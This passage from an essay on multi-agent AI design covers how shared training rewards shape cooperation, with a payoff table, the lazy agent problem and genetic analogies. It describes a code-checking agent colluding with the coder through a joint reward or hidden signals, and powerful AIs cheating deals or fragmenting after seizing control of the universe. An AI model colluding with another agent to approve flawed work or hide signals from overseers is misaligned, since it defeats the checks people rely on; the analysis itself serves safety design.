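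Designers can also give agents a shared interest during training. Reinforcement learning makes a system more likely to repeat actions that earned a reward, and designers choose which actions each reward applies to. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* (2025) describes a hypothetical game in which one model plays red, blue and green. If training adjusts red's moves using only red's score, red has no direct incentive to help green, even though the same network plays both. Models from two different companies could instead take turns in a conversation and receive one joint reward. Sharing a network is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for agents to share an interest.

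How designers divide a joint reward also matters. In Willis and colleagues' common-fund game, which doubles contributions and divides them equally, a player loses by contributing. The table compares the player's own payoff with two rewards designers could use instead.

| What each player receives | Gain from contributing 1 unit, group of 4 | Gain from contributing 1 unit, group of 64 |
|---|---|---|
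| Its own payoff | −0.50 | −0.97 |
| The group's average payoff | 0.25 | 0.016 |
| The group's total payoff | 1 | 1 |

Giving every agent the average reward makes contributing worthwhile, but only barely in a large group. Giving every agent the full total, as in the last row, is more like what happens in a genome. Under fair meiosis, an allele has a one-in-two chance of getting into each extra gamete the body leaves, however many other loci the genome has, because a gamete carries an allele for every locus. Designers can credit the full total to every agent because a training reward is a number and, unlike money, doesn't have to be divided.

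The disadvantage is that each agent's reward then depends on what all the others did. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* points out that when two copies of a model solve different parts of a mathematics problem, rewarding both for the joint result makes learning less efficient than rewarding each for its own part. The problem gets worse with more agents. If ten agents each do their part correctly 90 percent of the time, and the reward requires all ten to succeed, an agent that does its part correctly earns the reward only 39 percent of the time.

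Researchers who train teams of game-playing agents on a shared score have run into a related failure, which they call the lazy agent problem. Once one agent has learned to score, a second agent's clumsy early attempts to help can lower the team's result, so training pushes the second agent towards doing nothing, even though the two have a common interest.

A joint reward can also give agents a reason to collude against the people they work for. If one agent writes code, another checks it, and both earn a reward when the code passes, the checker gains by approving flawed code. Giving the checker a separate reward removes that incentive, but perhaps not all risk of collusion. Models with a shared training history may have similar goals and may agree more easily on hidden signals. A checker built from the same model as the coder could resemble a gene beside a driver, which can gain from helping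 the driver. A checker with separate training, rewards and memory would be more like a gene on another chromosome.

None of this would keep the paperclip and staple AIs from cheating once they had their goals. A shared reward can shape what agents want during training, but an agent that already wants staples has no reason to care about a score unless the score leads to staples. Shared reward is therefore more promising for preventing conflicts of goals than for getting agents to honor a lottery once they are in conflict.

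That leaves outside enforcers, who would have to notice cheating, be able to stop it and want to do so. Cloud companies and courts could often do this for agents that run on rented computers and spend their operators' money. Agents on the scale of Dai's example are a harder case, because an enforcer strong enough to hold both of them to a coin toss might also be strong enough to take the universe for itself.

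After a complete transfer, the successor could enforce the outcome, since it would have most of the power and a reason to protect the winner's goal. But cheats could arise inside it. Millidge compares large merged minds to the first animals, which evolved from single cells, and expects the merged minds to face an equivalent of cancer, in which some of the minds inside them start to reproduce for themselves.

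Cancer also shows that a shared fate doesn't always prevent cheating. A tumour usually dies with its host, but until then the cells that divide faster outnumber their neighbours, because the host's later death doesn't affect selection among the cells. A mind inside the successor could foresee that cheating would make the successor collapse, and could hold back if it had something to lose.

Distance would make such policing harder. To turn most of the universe into staples, the successor would have to operate near many stars, and light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. Millidge expects a mind spread over such distances to struggle to stay coherent, so the successor would have to send out separate AIs and rely on them to keep its goals. If it expected them to diverge too far, it might not send them.
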